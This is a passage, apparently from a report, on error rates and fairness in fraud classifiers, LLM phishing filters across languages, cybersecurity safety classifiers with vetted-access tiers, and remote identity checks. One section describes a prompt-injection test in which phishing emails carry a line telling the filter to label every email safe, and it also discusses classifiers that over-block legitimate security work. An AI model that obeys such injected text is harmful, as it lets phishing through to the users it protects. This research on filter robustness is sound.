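A bank's decisions can create these wrong labels. If it rejects an application, it never finds out whether the applicant was a criminal, yet banks commonly use rejected applications as examples of fraud when they train the next classifier. In the earlier example, the bank would label 5,950 applications as fraud: the 750 it caught, the 250 it missed and later discovered, and the 4,950 honest people it rejected. Fraud would appear about six times as common as it was, and 83% of the applicants labeled as criminals would be honest.

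In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) simulated this feedback with the bank's real data. They moved through the data a month at a time, retraining the classifier at each step, and from the second round onwards the training data included earlier classifiers' mistakes. Each time, they set the threshold so that the false positive rate appeared to be 5%. By the last round, the actual rate for older applicants had risen from 8% to 30%, while the rate for younger applicants was 15%.

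The bank would not notice, because the same wrong labels affect its measurements. It calculates the false positive rate using only people it believes to be honest. This leaves out honest people whom an earlier classifier rejected, although they are the ones a similar classifier is most likely to reject.

Pombal and colleagues also tried giving each age group its own threshold, so that the two false positive rates looked equal on the bank's labels. The true rates still tended to diverge as wrong labels accumulated. A classifier can therefore seem fair on the bank's data while becoming less fair to applicants. Discarding older training data brought the apparent and true rates closer together but seemed to widen the gap between age groups. A more direct solution would be to accept a small random sample of flagged applications and see which turn out to be fraudulent, but the bank would have to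 pay for the fraud it let in.

Criminals also adapt to classifiers. In a second simulation, two added features made fraud easy to detect in one group during training. By the time of the test, criminals had learned to avoid those signs, and both detection and fairness got worse. The classifiers had relied mainly on the two features and had missed some useful patterns in the rest of the data, so they did worse than classifiers trained without those features. The models that looked best before criminals adapted were not the best or the fairest afterwards. Banks therefore have reason not to choose a classifier only by how much of last year's fraud it catches.

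### What remedies cost in detection

One remedy is to correct suspicious labels before training. Sulaiman and Roy (2025) tested this on Variant II in *GFLC*. They gave wrong labels to 5%, 10% or 20% of applicants aged 50 and over, then used a method that changes labels when they conflict with those of similar applications. The method stops when both age groups have nearly the same share of fraud labels.

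The new method's AUC, the probability that a random fraudulent application gets a higher score than a random honest one, was 0.874 with 5% wrong labels and 0.799 with 20%, compared with 0.813 and 0.752 for a rival method. At one threshold, with 5% wrong labels, the new method wrongly flagged about 5% of honest applicants and caught 45% of fraud, while the rival flagged 10% and caught 50%. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the rival's results are averages over 50 randomly chosen settings.

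A larger problem with using it at a bank is that the two groups' real fraud rates can differ. They were equal in the test because Sulaiman and Roy had shuffled the applicants' ages beforehand. In the original bank's data, fraud was twice as common in the older group, so making the labeled rates equal would mean marking some real fraud as honest or some honest people as criminals. The wrong labels in the test were also random, whereas a bank's wrong labels are concentrated among honest people who look suspicious, which probably makes them harder to find.

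Weighting training examples differently has produced better results on the bank's real data. In *Fairness-Aware Data Valuation for Supervised Learning*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2023) gave more weight to applications that were hard to classify as fraudulent or honest and for which the applicant's age group was hard to predict. This improved fairness ratios by up to 40 percentage points and reduced detection by less than one point. Some models caught about 77% of fraud with a fairness ratio above 0.85.

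For example, suppose the ratio of false positive rates rises from 0.45 to 0.85 while the overall rate stays at 5%. The rate for older applicants would fall from about 9% to 6%, and the rate for younger ones would rise from 4% to 5%. Losing one point of detection would mean missing ten more frauds in every thousand. That seems worthwhile for applicants, though Jesus and colleagues note that a drop of a few points in detection can cost a bank millions. The loss in detection may also be larger than these results suggest, because the researchers tried many more settings for their own method than for the others and compared the results on the test data.

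Remedies are harder to apply when both fraud and one of the groups are rare, which *Fair for a few* (Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues, 2025) calls "doubly imbalanced" data. Of its 900,000 training records, taken from the base dataset, only 1,332 were frauds in the older group. That group made up 4.3% of the records, compared with 23% in the suite's own description. The dataset gives ages in decades, so the difference may come from whether people in their fifties count as old. Fraud was 3.5 times as common in this smaller group as among everyone else, compared with twice as common under the usual age division.

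Without rebalancing the training data, three of the four ordinary classifiers that Yalcin and colleagues tested caught almost no fraud, yet all three were 99% accurate. The 50% threshold probably has much to do with this, since few applications reach that probability of fraud when only 1% are fraudulent. An existing fairness method also caught no fraud. After they balanced the training data by both age group and fraud, it caught 53% of fraud but rejected about 28% of honest applicants, far above the 5% that banks accept.

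They then searched for a less drastic balance. The best random forest seemed perfectly fair, flagging older and younger applicants at the same rate. But this test had only 1,000 records, which would include about 11 frauds and 43 older people if it matched the full dataset, so one decision could change the result substantially. On a test set of about 100,000 records, the same approach flagged older applicants 0.575 times as often as younger ones. It caught 22% of fraud, and 17% of its flags were correct. Yalcin and colleagues consider the deterioration acceptable, but 0.575 is well below the range of 0.8 to 1.2 they describe as fair.

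Dong and Quan (2026), in *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness*, aimed for a different kind of fairness, in which changing only an applicant's recorded age does not change the score. They trained a neural network on the base dataset with a penalty for letting age affect how it combined features. The penalty removed the effect of changing the recorded age and reduced detection only slightly, with the AUC falling from 0.8925 to 0.8910.

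A classifier that never received the applicant's age would also pass this test. The penalty also reduced the influence of some related features, such as time at a previous address, but large differences in error rates remained. Across nine age groups, the largest gap in detection rates fell only from 0.857 to 0.714 on the test data.

Those two numbers are six sevenths and five sevenths, which suggests that the gap depended on an age group with only seven frauds in the test data. If the classifier caught five of the seven, the 95% confidence interval for that group's detection rate would be 29% to 96%. On the much larger training set, the gap fell from 0.60 to 0.23, so the method may have helped more than the test result suggests. Measuring a detection rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100 frauds per age group, or around 10,000 applications in each group when 1% are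 fraudulent.

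## Language models as security filters: tests across languages and users

The bank's fraud detectors learned from hundreds of thousands of labelled applications. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can work as a security filter without such training. For example, a program can send it an email with the question "Is this phishing?" Developers also put filters on language models to stop people from using them for cyberattacks. An email filter may make more errors in some languages than in others, and a cyberattack filter may block people whose legitimate work resembles an attack.

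### How a language model labels an email

Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and xAI's Grok-3. They placed each email inside a fixed prompt that told the model to act as an email security analyst and answer only "Phishing Email" or "Safe Email". One version of the prompt also listed five warning signs, which a shorter version left out: an urgent or manipulative tone, suspicious links or senders, requests for sensitive information, irregular grammar or style, and a lack of professional structure.

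A filter like this gives a label without a score, so it has no threshold to adjust, but changing the prompt's wording can have a similar effect. On 200 English emails, 20 of them phishing, Grok-3 caught nearly all the phishing emails when the prompt listed warning signs, but only 34% of its flags were correct. With a shorter prompt, it caught 65%, and 71% of its flags were correct.

Errors might depend on language for several reasons. Zhou (2025) points out in *Can MLLMs Detect Phishing?* that current models are trained mainly on English. Models also process text in short pieces called tokens, and some languages require more tokens than others. *AgentShield* (2026), a paper on detecting hijacked AI agents, found that Kurdish text takes 2.3 to 3.9 times as many tokens as English in two of OpenAI's systems. The warning signs may also work less well outside English, since what sounds urgent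 or unprofessional varies between cultures.

### False alarms in Bangla, Chinese and Hindi

For their language test, Hasan and colleagues machine-translated 170 legitimate and 9 phishing emails from English into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. The table shows the false positive rates, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the number of emails.

| Model | English | Bangla | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
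| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% (1–6%) | 30.6% (24–38%) | 17.1% (12–23%) | 24.7% (19–32%) |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% (6–15%) | 12.9% (9–19%) | 14.1% (10–20%) | 14.1% (10–20%) |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% (18–31%) | 44.1% (37–52%) | 44.7% (37–52%) | 41.2% (34–49%) |

For Claude and Grok-3, the English and Bangla intervals are so far apart that the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Claude wrongly flagged 4 emails in English and 52 in Bangla. Because the emails were the same, it must have wrongly flagged at least 48 of them only in Bangla and at most 4 only in English.

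The result for GPT-4o is much weaker. It wrongly flagged 17 emails in English and 22 in Bangla. Even if all 17 were among the 22, only five emails changed label, and all five would change in the same direction by chance about one time in 16. The test doesn't establish a disparity for GPT-4o, though it can't rule out a gap of several percentage points.

Two thirds of Claude's flags were correct in English but only 15% in Bangla, where 52 of the 61 flagged emails were legitimate. A mail service that hid flagged messages would have hidden nearly a third of its Bangla users' legitimate mail. The choice of model mattered as much as the language. GPT-4o raised fewer false alarms in Bangla than Grok-3 did in English.

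The test gives almost no information about missed attacks, because each miss rate is based on only nine phishing emails. Each model missed one or none of them in each language. Claude missed one in English (11%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 44%) and none in Bangla (0%, with an interval of 0% to 30%). A filter that missed a fifth of all Bangla phishing would still catch all nine emails about 13% of the time. These results are compatible with much better protection in Bangla, much worse protection, or no difference.

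### What translation adds

The Bangla emails were machine translations of English ones, so the test changed both the language and whether the text was a translation. Machine translation can produce clumsy sentences, and the longer prompt lists irregular grammar and style among the signs the model should look for. Some of the false alarms may therefore be due to clumsy wording that real emails from Bangla speakers would not have. The translated emails also kept the subject matter of English-language correspondence, which may look odd in Bangla.

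All three models were tested on the same translations, and GPT-4o's false positive rate barely changed, so the translations can't have been bad enough to make every model flag them. Claude might still be more sensitive to clumsy wording than GPT-4o. A simple check would be to translate the Bangla emails back into English and test them again. If Claude still flagged many of them, poor translation would be a better explanation than the language itself. Testing emails that Bangla speakers had sent and received would be better still, because it would measure the errors those people face.

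Zhou kept the emails in English and changed only the language of the prompt, as when a Chinese-speaking researcher asks a chatbot whether an English email is a scam. The test used five models, 1,000 AI-written phishing emails aimed at academics, and 200 phishing images. Every model detected fewer of both the emails and the images with the Chinese prompt. GPT-4o missed almost all the emails with either prompt. Detection of emails fell by 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points for the other four models, and detection of images fell by 6.5 to 10.4 points across all five.

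This is fairly good evidence that the user's language can affect protection even when the attack stays the same. But Zhou's test contained no legitimate emails, so it's unclear whether the models became worse at recognising phishing or just less inclined to flag anything. A filter that flagged every email would have scored 100% on this test, slightly above the 99% that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored with an English prompt.

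### Fraud in English and Chinese

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Fraud-R1*. They had a language model turn 146 real fraud cases into 2,141 fraudulent messages, half in English and half in Chinese. Each message had three follow-ups, which added false credentials, then urgency, then emotional pressure. The model under test either advised a user or played the recipient of the message. If it asked for more details, it received the next follow-up. Another model judged whether the tested model had recognised the fraud within four rounds.

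Overall, the 15 models recognised between 39% and 93% of the fraud. All except Doubao-lite-32k did better in English than in Chinese, and the gap was especially wide for Meta's Llama models. The model's role could also matter a great deal. GPT-4o recognised 77% of fake job postings when it gave advice, but only 1% when it role-played.

*Fraud-R1* has about 1,070 original messages in each language, so sample size is less of a problem than it was with the nine phishing emails. A more serious concern is that the English and Chinese messages may not have been equally hard to recognise as fraud. The model that wrote them might have produced more convincing fraud in Chinese. The judging model might also have been less accurate in Chinese. Because every message was fraudulent, *Fraud-R1*, like Zhou's test, provides no false positive rate.

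Hasan and colleagues found more false alarms in Chinese, while Yang and colleagues found more missed fraud. If a single model made both errors more often in Chinese, a stricter or more lenient prompt could reduce one error only by increasing the other. Neither study shows that a single model does this, since they tested different models on different tasks and neither measured both errors well.

### Rewritten emails and hidden instructions

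Hasan and colleagues also tested whether better writing helps phishing emails get past the models. They took 200 phishing emails that all three models had caught and asked GPT-4o to rewrite them in professional language without changing their meaning. After they removed failed rewrites, 189 emails remained. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 24 of these (12.7%), GPT-4o missed 8 (4.2%) and Grok-3 missed none. Grok-3 also wrongly flagged 24% of legitimate English emails in the language test, so its perfect score may partly reflect a tendency to flag too much.

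They did not break these results down by language, so the test can't show a robustness disparity, but it suggests how one might arise. Criminals can easily have a language model correct their grammar, so a filter that relies on irregular grammar would catch fewer of them while still flagging the many honest people who make mistakes when they write emails in a second language.

Phishing emails can also contain instructions addressed to the filter, an attack called prompt injection. Hasan and colleagues took 1,000 phishing emails and added a line to each telling the model to classify all emails as safe. Grok-3 then labelled 12.3% of them safe, GPT-4o 4.2% and Claude 1.3%. Some of these may be ordinary errors, because the test did not exclude emails that the models would have missed without the added line. When they added this and five other instructions to the 189 rewritten emails, each model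 missed less than 3%. These tests did not compare languages either.

Developers have since replaced the models in all of these studies. *AgentShield* is more recent but also used older models. It measured how often a system detected that an attacker had hijacked an AI agent. It reports that detection rates for English and Kurdish attacks differed by 6.4 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini and 1.9 with the more capable DeepSeek-V3. The first figure is doubtful because the paper also lists GPT-4o-mini's detection rates as 45.3% in English and 34.4% in Kurdish, a difference of 10.9 points. DeepSeek-V3 had the smaller gap but detected fewer of the English attacks (26.6%). It is still unclear whether late-2026 models such as GPT-6.2 Astra make more errors on phishing in some languages than in others.

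### Filters that block cybersecurity requests

A request to a language model can be an attack too, for example if a criminal asks it to write malware. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with security classifiers that monitor conversations and block potentially harmful cybersecurity work. Anthropic sorts such work into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
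- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing, in which a security professional tries to break into a system with its owner's permission. The classifiers block these too, although they are routine work for many professionals.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems. The classifiers allow many of these requests but still block a large fraction.
- Benign uses, such as debugging and analysing logs, which the classifiers should allow but sometimes block by mistake.

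Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this a "safety margin", which has the same effect as a low threshold. The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

After researchers at Amazon found a way around Anthropic's safeguards, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, less capable models could find the same software flaws that the technique had revealed, so the change may have prevented little harm. False positives also do limited harm, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the blocked requests instead.

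Anthropic has published comparisons between models but no false positive rate for these classifiers. It reported that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. SecurityWeek reported that the company expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. That figure includes both correct and mistaken interventions, so it doesn't show how many legitimate requests either model blocks.

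OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that safeguards can block legitimate defensive work, and reports how often the company's models completed a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system. The general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted organisations, completed 95%. These figures don't give a false positive rate, because the same request could come from an authorised tester or a thief.

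Outsiders can measure some false positives. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test by the pseudonymous seconds0, Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions, all 43 of them about biology, chemistry or medicine. It blocked none of the 15 on computer security, but with so few questions the true block rate could be as high as 20%. Textbook questions are also much less likely to resemble an attack than a security professional's daily work is. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

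Anthropic's and OpenAI's descriptions of these safeguards do not break down mistaken blocks by the user's language, country or type of employer, so they do not show whether, for example, a request to debug code is more likely to be blocked when the comments are in Hindi.

### Who qualifies for wider access

Anthropic and OpenAI both let vetted users do security work that the standard safeguards would block. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses them. The table combines the tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) with those of Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme.

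| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users |
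| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Analysing malware, responding to attacks | Individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations |

An individual applying to Anthropic needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, and can expect a decision in about two days. OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, pay for a plan, verify their identity and own a physical security key. It also considers how well they can strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem.

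Red Team Access requires much more evidence. A testing firm can qualify with a professional accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certifications, and supply a recent work document or client reference. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but warns that high demand is causing delays.

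Anthropic warns approved users that its classifiers may still block permitted work. With OpenAI's lower tier, Blue, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2% of advanced requests, up from 1.5%, although Blue is not meant for most of that work. Blue also leaves the standard safeguards in place on OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Individuals can't apply for Red, so most of them have reduced safeguards only on older models. OpenAI says it is working to give Blue users reduced safeguards on Astra. Anthropic's Defense Access already gives individuals reduced safeguards on the company's most capable models.

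### Security and unequal access

The main security argument for tiers is that a request's wording is often not enough to determine whether it is legitimate. Suppose 10,000 unverified users ask for the same working exploit, and 5% of them are criminals. Granting every request would help 500 criminals. If vetting reduced the share to 0.05%, granting 10,000 requests would help five. Verified identity gives the filter information that the text lacks, much as a better feature helped the login check judge group B in the theory section. Without it, a company would have to block all 10,000 requests or accept far more misuse.

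As with separate thresholds, criminals have a reason to imitate the group that gets lenient treatment or to steal its accounts. The companies try to prevent this with security keys, monitoring and limits on who may use the access, but these measures also make the vetted group harder to join.

Critics object that this system favours large or well-connected organisations. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares it to banks' identity checks and notes that offensive security research can no longer be done from an anonymous account. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher who was blocked in the morning and approved about three hours later. It suggests that early approvals favoured people with published work and ties to a specific organisation. That impression is based on only a few cases, but the formal requirements also favour established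 companies, which can provide certifications, accreditations and audited security programmes more easily than a skilled person working alone.

The companies have tried to limit this effect. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promises objective criteria and access for legitimate users "large and small". Anthropic's separate route for smaller firms is a more concrete concession, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces grants for open-source security work. Neither lets independent penetration testers apply for the higher tiers as individuals.

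Location can also affect which models a user can access. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists an organisation's legal environment among the factors that affect eligibility, along with the risk that someone could divert the technology or compel access to it. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government. In June 2026, US export controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then restored access to Mythos 5, starting with a set of US organisations. There may be good security reasons for these rules, but they can leave equally skilled defenders in different countries with different tools.

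Vetting is also a form of classification and can wrongly reject legitimate applicants. Suppose a company approves 95% of qualified large testing firms but only 60% of qualified small ones, perhaps because small firms have fewer documents to show. If approved firms can complete 95% of advanced requests and rejected firms 1.5%, as in OpenAI's test, large firms would complete about 90% of their legitimate requests and small firms about 58%. A test of the filter alone would miss this disparity, because the filter would treat identical requests from approved firms the same way. Measuring it would require approval rates for qualified applicants by size and country, which neither company's programme pages provide.

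## Tests of identity checks with volunteers

Many banks and government services check a new user's identity by asking for photographs of an identity document and the user's face. Tests with volunteers suit these checks well because researchers can confirm that each volunteer is genuine and ask about age, race and skin tone, neither of which was possible with Telenor's login records.

### Three checks and their errors

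The user usually takes the photographs with a phone. Software then makes three decisions, each of which can be wrong in two ways.

| Check | Question | Share of honest users rejected | Share of attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | Is the document genuine? | Document false rejection rate | Document false acceptance rate |
| Selfie match | Does the selfie show the person pictured on the document? | False non-match rate | False match rate |
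| Liveness detection | Is a real person in front of the camera, and not a printed photo or a screen? | Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) |

The third column lists false positive rates and the fourth lists false negative rates, in the sense used for security classifiers. Biometrics researchers often use these terms the other way round because they count a successful match as the positive result, so their "false negative rate" is usually the share of honest users rejected.

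A selfie matcher gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and accepts the pair if the score is high enough. Requiring a higher score stops more impostors but rejects more honest users. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which tests language models as face matchers, calculates both error rates at 201 values of the required score, overall and for each demographic group.

Honest users have to pass all three checks, so the full process can wrongly reject more of them than any single check does. Suppose the checks wrongly reject 4%, 3% and 5% of honest users. If the errors are independent, about 88% (0.96 × 0.97 × 0.95) pass all three and about 12% are rejected.

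A thief may have to beat only one check. A forged licence with the thief's own photo should pass the selfie match and liveness detection, so only the document check can stop it. A thief who steals a genuine licence from someone who looks similar has to fool only the selfie match. If the thief holds a printed photo of the owner up to the camera, liveness detection is the main obstacle. A process can therefore reject many honest people and still be easy to defeat at its weakest check.

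### Five products and 3,991 volunteers

The US General Services Administration (GSA) runs Login.gov, a service with more than 100 million users that lets people sign in to government websites. Its use is growing because federal agencies must now adopt it under a two-year rollout, according to *White House makes Login.gov mandate final with two-year governmentwide rollout* (Kimery, 2026). GSA wanted to know whether remote identity checks would keep some groups from getting government services.

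*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial products on 3,991 people with GSA's support. GSA recruited them between August 2023 and April 2024 through community outreach, social media and survey panels. Participants reported their age, gender, race and skin tone, then used their own phones to photograph their identity card and themselves once for each product, in random order. They did not learn whether they had passed. The researchers replaced the products' names with animal names.

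| Product | Honest users rejected | Range counted as equitable | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants (below) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black participants and people with the darkest skin tones (above) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None |

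Dingo was the only product that clearly treated a group worse than its average, rejecting more than 21.3% of Black participants and more than 21.3% of people with the darkest skin tones. These groups probably overlap a great deal, so the two results should not count as separate findings. Wombat rejected fewer than 9.7% of Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, which the study also classed as inequitable. Hedgehog rejected every group at a similar, very high rate.

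The group with the darkest skin tones had 576 people. If Dingo rejected only slightly more than 21.3% of them, the 95% confidence interval would be about 18% to 25%, which is entirely above Dingo's overall rejection rate of 15.8%.

### What "equitable" meant

Fatima and colleagues compared 13 groups on each of five products, or 65 rates. With ordinary 95% intervals, about three of the 65 would look unusual by chance even if every product treated everyone equally. To avoid such false alarms, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples from their participants for each product and noted the largest change in any group's rate each time. They used these changes to set one margin for all 13 groups.

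This method makes findings of unfairness more credible but real disparities easier to miss. Badger could have rejected 7% of one group and 22% of another and still counted as equitable. The margin depends mostly on the smallest groups but applies to all of them. Suppose Badger rejected 12% of 2,000 men and 17% of 2,000 women. That gap would almost certainly be real, but both rates would be well within the equitable range. NIST's 2025 identity guidelines, as *Position* (2026) describes them, set a stricter limit, under which no group's error rate may be more than 25% worse than the overall rate. For Marmot's rejections, the ceiling would be 13.1% instead of 15%.

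Testing each product separately also hides a pattern across them. For people with the darkest skin tones, the rejection rates of Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger were all close to the upper limit, and Dingo's was above it. None of the first three results is convincing alone, but rates near or above the limit in four out of five products suggest a shared difficulty, perhaps in how phone cameras photograph dark skin. However, all four results come from the same 576 people, so they are not independent.

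### What the GSA study left out

The published rates cover the whole process, so they do not show which check rejected people. Dingo's disparity could come from the document check, the selfie match, liveness detection or a failure to capture a usable photo, and each cause would need a different remedy. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reports that the final report was to analyse every step. GSA promised to publish it in fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, but does not appear to have done so.

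The researchers also submitted some known fraudulent transactions so that companies could not simply tune their products to accept everyone, but they excluded the outcomes from their results. The study therefore does not show whether Marmot rejected the fewest honest people because it was accurate or because it was lenient. An agency would need to know which before choosing it, because a lenient product could let thieves use other people's identities.

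The published comparison covers only age, gender, race and skin tone, although the test platform also recorded each phone's camera resolution and operating system. People with cheap phones could have faced more rejections in every one of these groups, and the comparison would not show it.

### The Homeland Security rally

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested each check separately in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally and measured both missed attacks and wrongful rejections. It set a minimum standard and a stricter goal for each measure.

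For the selfie match, 1,632 volunteers tried 16 companies' systems at a test site in Maryland, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten systems met all the minimum standards and five met all the goals, though one standard was much harder to meet than the rest. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that three systems failed to match more than half of honest users. Problems often began before the software compared any faces, when it had to find and crop the photo on the identity document.

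DHS also compared random impostors with impostors who were demographically similar to the document's owner. On the median system, false matches were 11 times as common with similar impostors. At that ratio, a system that wrongly accepts one random impostor in 10,000 would accept about one similar impostor in 900. Only seven of the 16 systems had acceptable rates against similar impostors. A thief with several stolen licences would pick one whose owner looks similar, so the higher rate is the more realistic measure of security.

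This elevenfold difference is between types of impostor. It would exist even if every group had the same false match rate, so it does not show a disparity between groups. To find one, DHS would have to compare, for example, the false match rate for older women impersonating older women with the rate for younger men impersonating younger men.

The other two checks did worse. The table shows how many systems met at least the minimum standard for each error, based on Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* and *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Active liveness systems ask the user to do something, such as turn their head, while passive ones only analyse the images.

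| Check | Systems tested | Accepted enough honest users | Stopped enough attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Active liveness | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Passive liveness | 12 | 8 | 1 |

Most passive systems were convenient for honest users but let too many attacks through. One document checker rejected over 97% of genuine documents and accepted over 10% of fakes, so fakes were more than three times as likely as genuine documents to pass.

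The document results also show why wrongful rejections alone are a poor basis for choosing a product. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that Incode's system rejected 0.6% of genuine documents and accepted 13.8% of fakes, while Microblink's rejected 3.15% and accepted 0.88%. Incode's system would look better in a study designed like GSA's, although it accepted about 16 times as many fakes.

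### Which results covered user groups

DHS looked for differences between groups in the selfie-matching test. For a couple of companies, failures to extract the photo from the document were associated with demographic differences, though for most companies such failures were rare in every group. This is evidence that a disparity can arise before face matching begins, but the press accounts do not report which groups were affected or by how much.

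The only information about groups in the 2025 liveness detection tests comes from Paravision, a company that took part. It says DHS found that some active systems had higher error rates among older users. This is plausible because active systems require people to follow instructions, but Paravision sells a passive system and benefits from the comparison. Paravision also does not say which of the two error rates it means.

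The published accounts of the document test contain no results by group. The test's genuine documents came from Maryland and California, so it also could not show whether the software works less well on licences from other states. GSA recruited across the US and its territories so that its study would include most kinds of state and territorial identity card, but Fatima and colleagues did not compare them. A document checker trained mainly on cards from large states could disadvantage residents of small ones, just as the malware detectors trained on Google Play apps did badly on apps from other stores.

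The rally's predecessor, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, provides the clearest sign that anyone has broken down missed attacks by group. In Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, the company Idemia says its system stopped every attack in each gender, race and skin tone group. The relevant group for a missed attack is that of the person being impersonated, because that person loses money or has an account opened in their name. Even if a system stopped all of 100 attacks on a group, its true rate of missed attacks could be almost 4%.

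Idemia's result is also weak evidence about its competitors' systems. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, another system in that test missed 88% of attacks with screens and printouts, while the median system missed 2%. Error rates varied significantly between phone models, both for honest users and for attacks. This could put poorer users at a disadvantage if error rates are higher on cheaper phones.

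Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports that in the same programme's selfie-matching test, the more effective systems also performed consistently across demographic groups. GSA's results fit that pattern only loosely. Marmot had the lowest rejection rate and no group outside its range, but Wombat, which was almost as accurate overall as Badger, had one group outside its range.

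### Earlier research on liveness detection

Research on fairness in liveness detection started late. *Demographic Bias in Presentation Attack Detection of Iris Recognition Systems* (2020) was, by its own account, the first analysis of demographic bias in detecting fake biometrics of any kind. It compared results for men and women on iris-scan systems, which an attacker can try to fool with textured contact lenses. The paper distinguishes a difference in the scores that two groups receive from a difference in their error rates at a particular threshold. A service can change the difference in error rates by moving the threshold, but changing the difference in scores usually requires a better classifier.

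Fang and colleagues (2022) studied the fairness of liveness detection for faces. Kleidermacher and colleagues explain that most public collections of face attacks did not record people's demographic traits, so nobody could use them to test fairness. Fang and colleagues therefore combined six of the nine popular collections. They concluded that demographic and other characteristics can both affect fairness, and that the training data and the choice of threshold can each introduce bias. Kleidermacher and colleagues knew of only two papers on the subject at the time.

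*Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) compares two common neural network designs and reports that the problem remains unsolved. It describes one remedy, FairSWAP, that alters the training images and improved results across groups without reducing detection. Another remedy sets a separate threshold for each ethnic group, but an attacker can then choose to print a face from the group with the most lenient threshold, as the theory section describes.

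### Face matching on stored photographs

NIST runs the largest tests of face matching, using stored photographs instead of volunteers. In 2019, it examined nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images of over 8 million people. NIST found that most performed differently for different demographic groups, and that the size of the difference depended on the algorithm, its use and the data.

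These algorithms are old, but newer ones still have the problem. A table in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, updated in March 2025, summarises how both error rates vary by age, sex and race for algorithms that compare two photographs. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the disparities persisted in the results from September 2026, even as different companies took the lead.

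NIST's tests have the advantage of size. Measuring a false match rate of one in 10,000 separately for each group takes an enormous number of comparisons, which 18 million photographs supply far more easily than 4,000 volunteers do. But the tests cover only the matching algorithm, leaving out the camera, the on-screen instructions, the document check and liveness detection. Three of GSA's five products used matching algorithms that NIST had tested, and the best of the five still rejected one honest user in ten. A GSA spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW in 2024 that Login.gov used one of the best-performing algorithms in NIST's tests, but matching is only one of the three steps in the identity check.

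### Fingerprints and image quality

In fingerprint recognition, it can be hard to tell whether a small gap between groups is real. *On Demographic Bias in Fingerprint Recognition* (Godbole, Grosz and colleagues, 2022) tested a commercial matcher, Verifinger, and a neural network, DeepPrint, on Black and white people, using police records of 15,468 people who had been arrested repeatedly.

| Matcher | Black people wrongly rejected | White people wrongly rejected | Gap | Ratio |
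|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifinger | 0.32% | 0.53% | 0.2 points | 1.7 |
| DeepPrint | 5.5% | 8.7% | 3.2 points | 1.6 |

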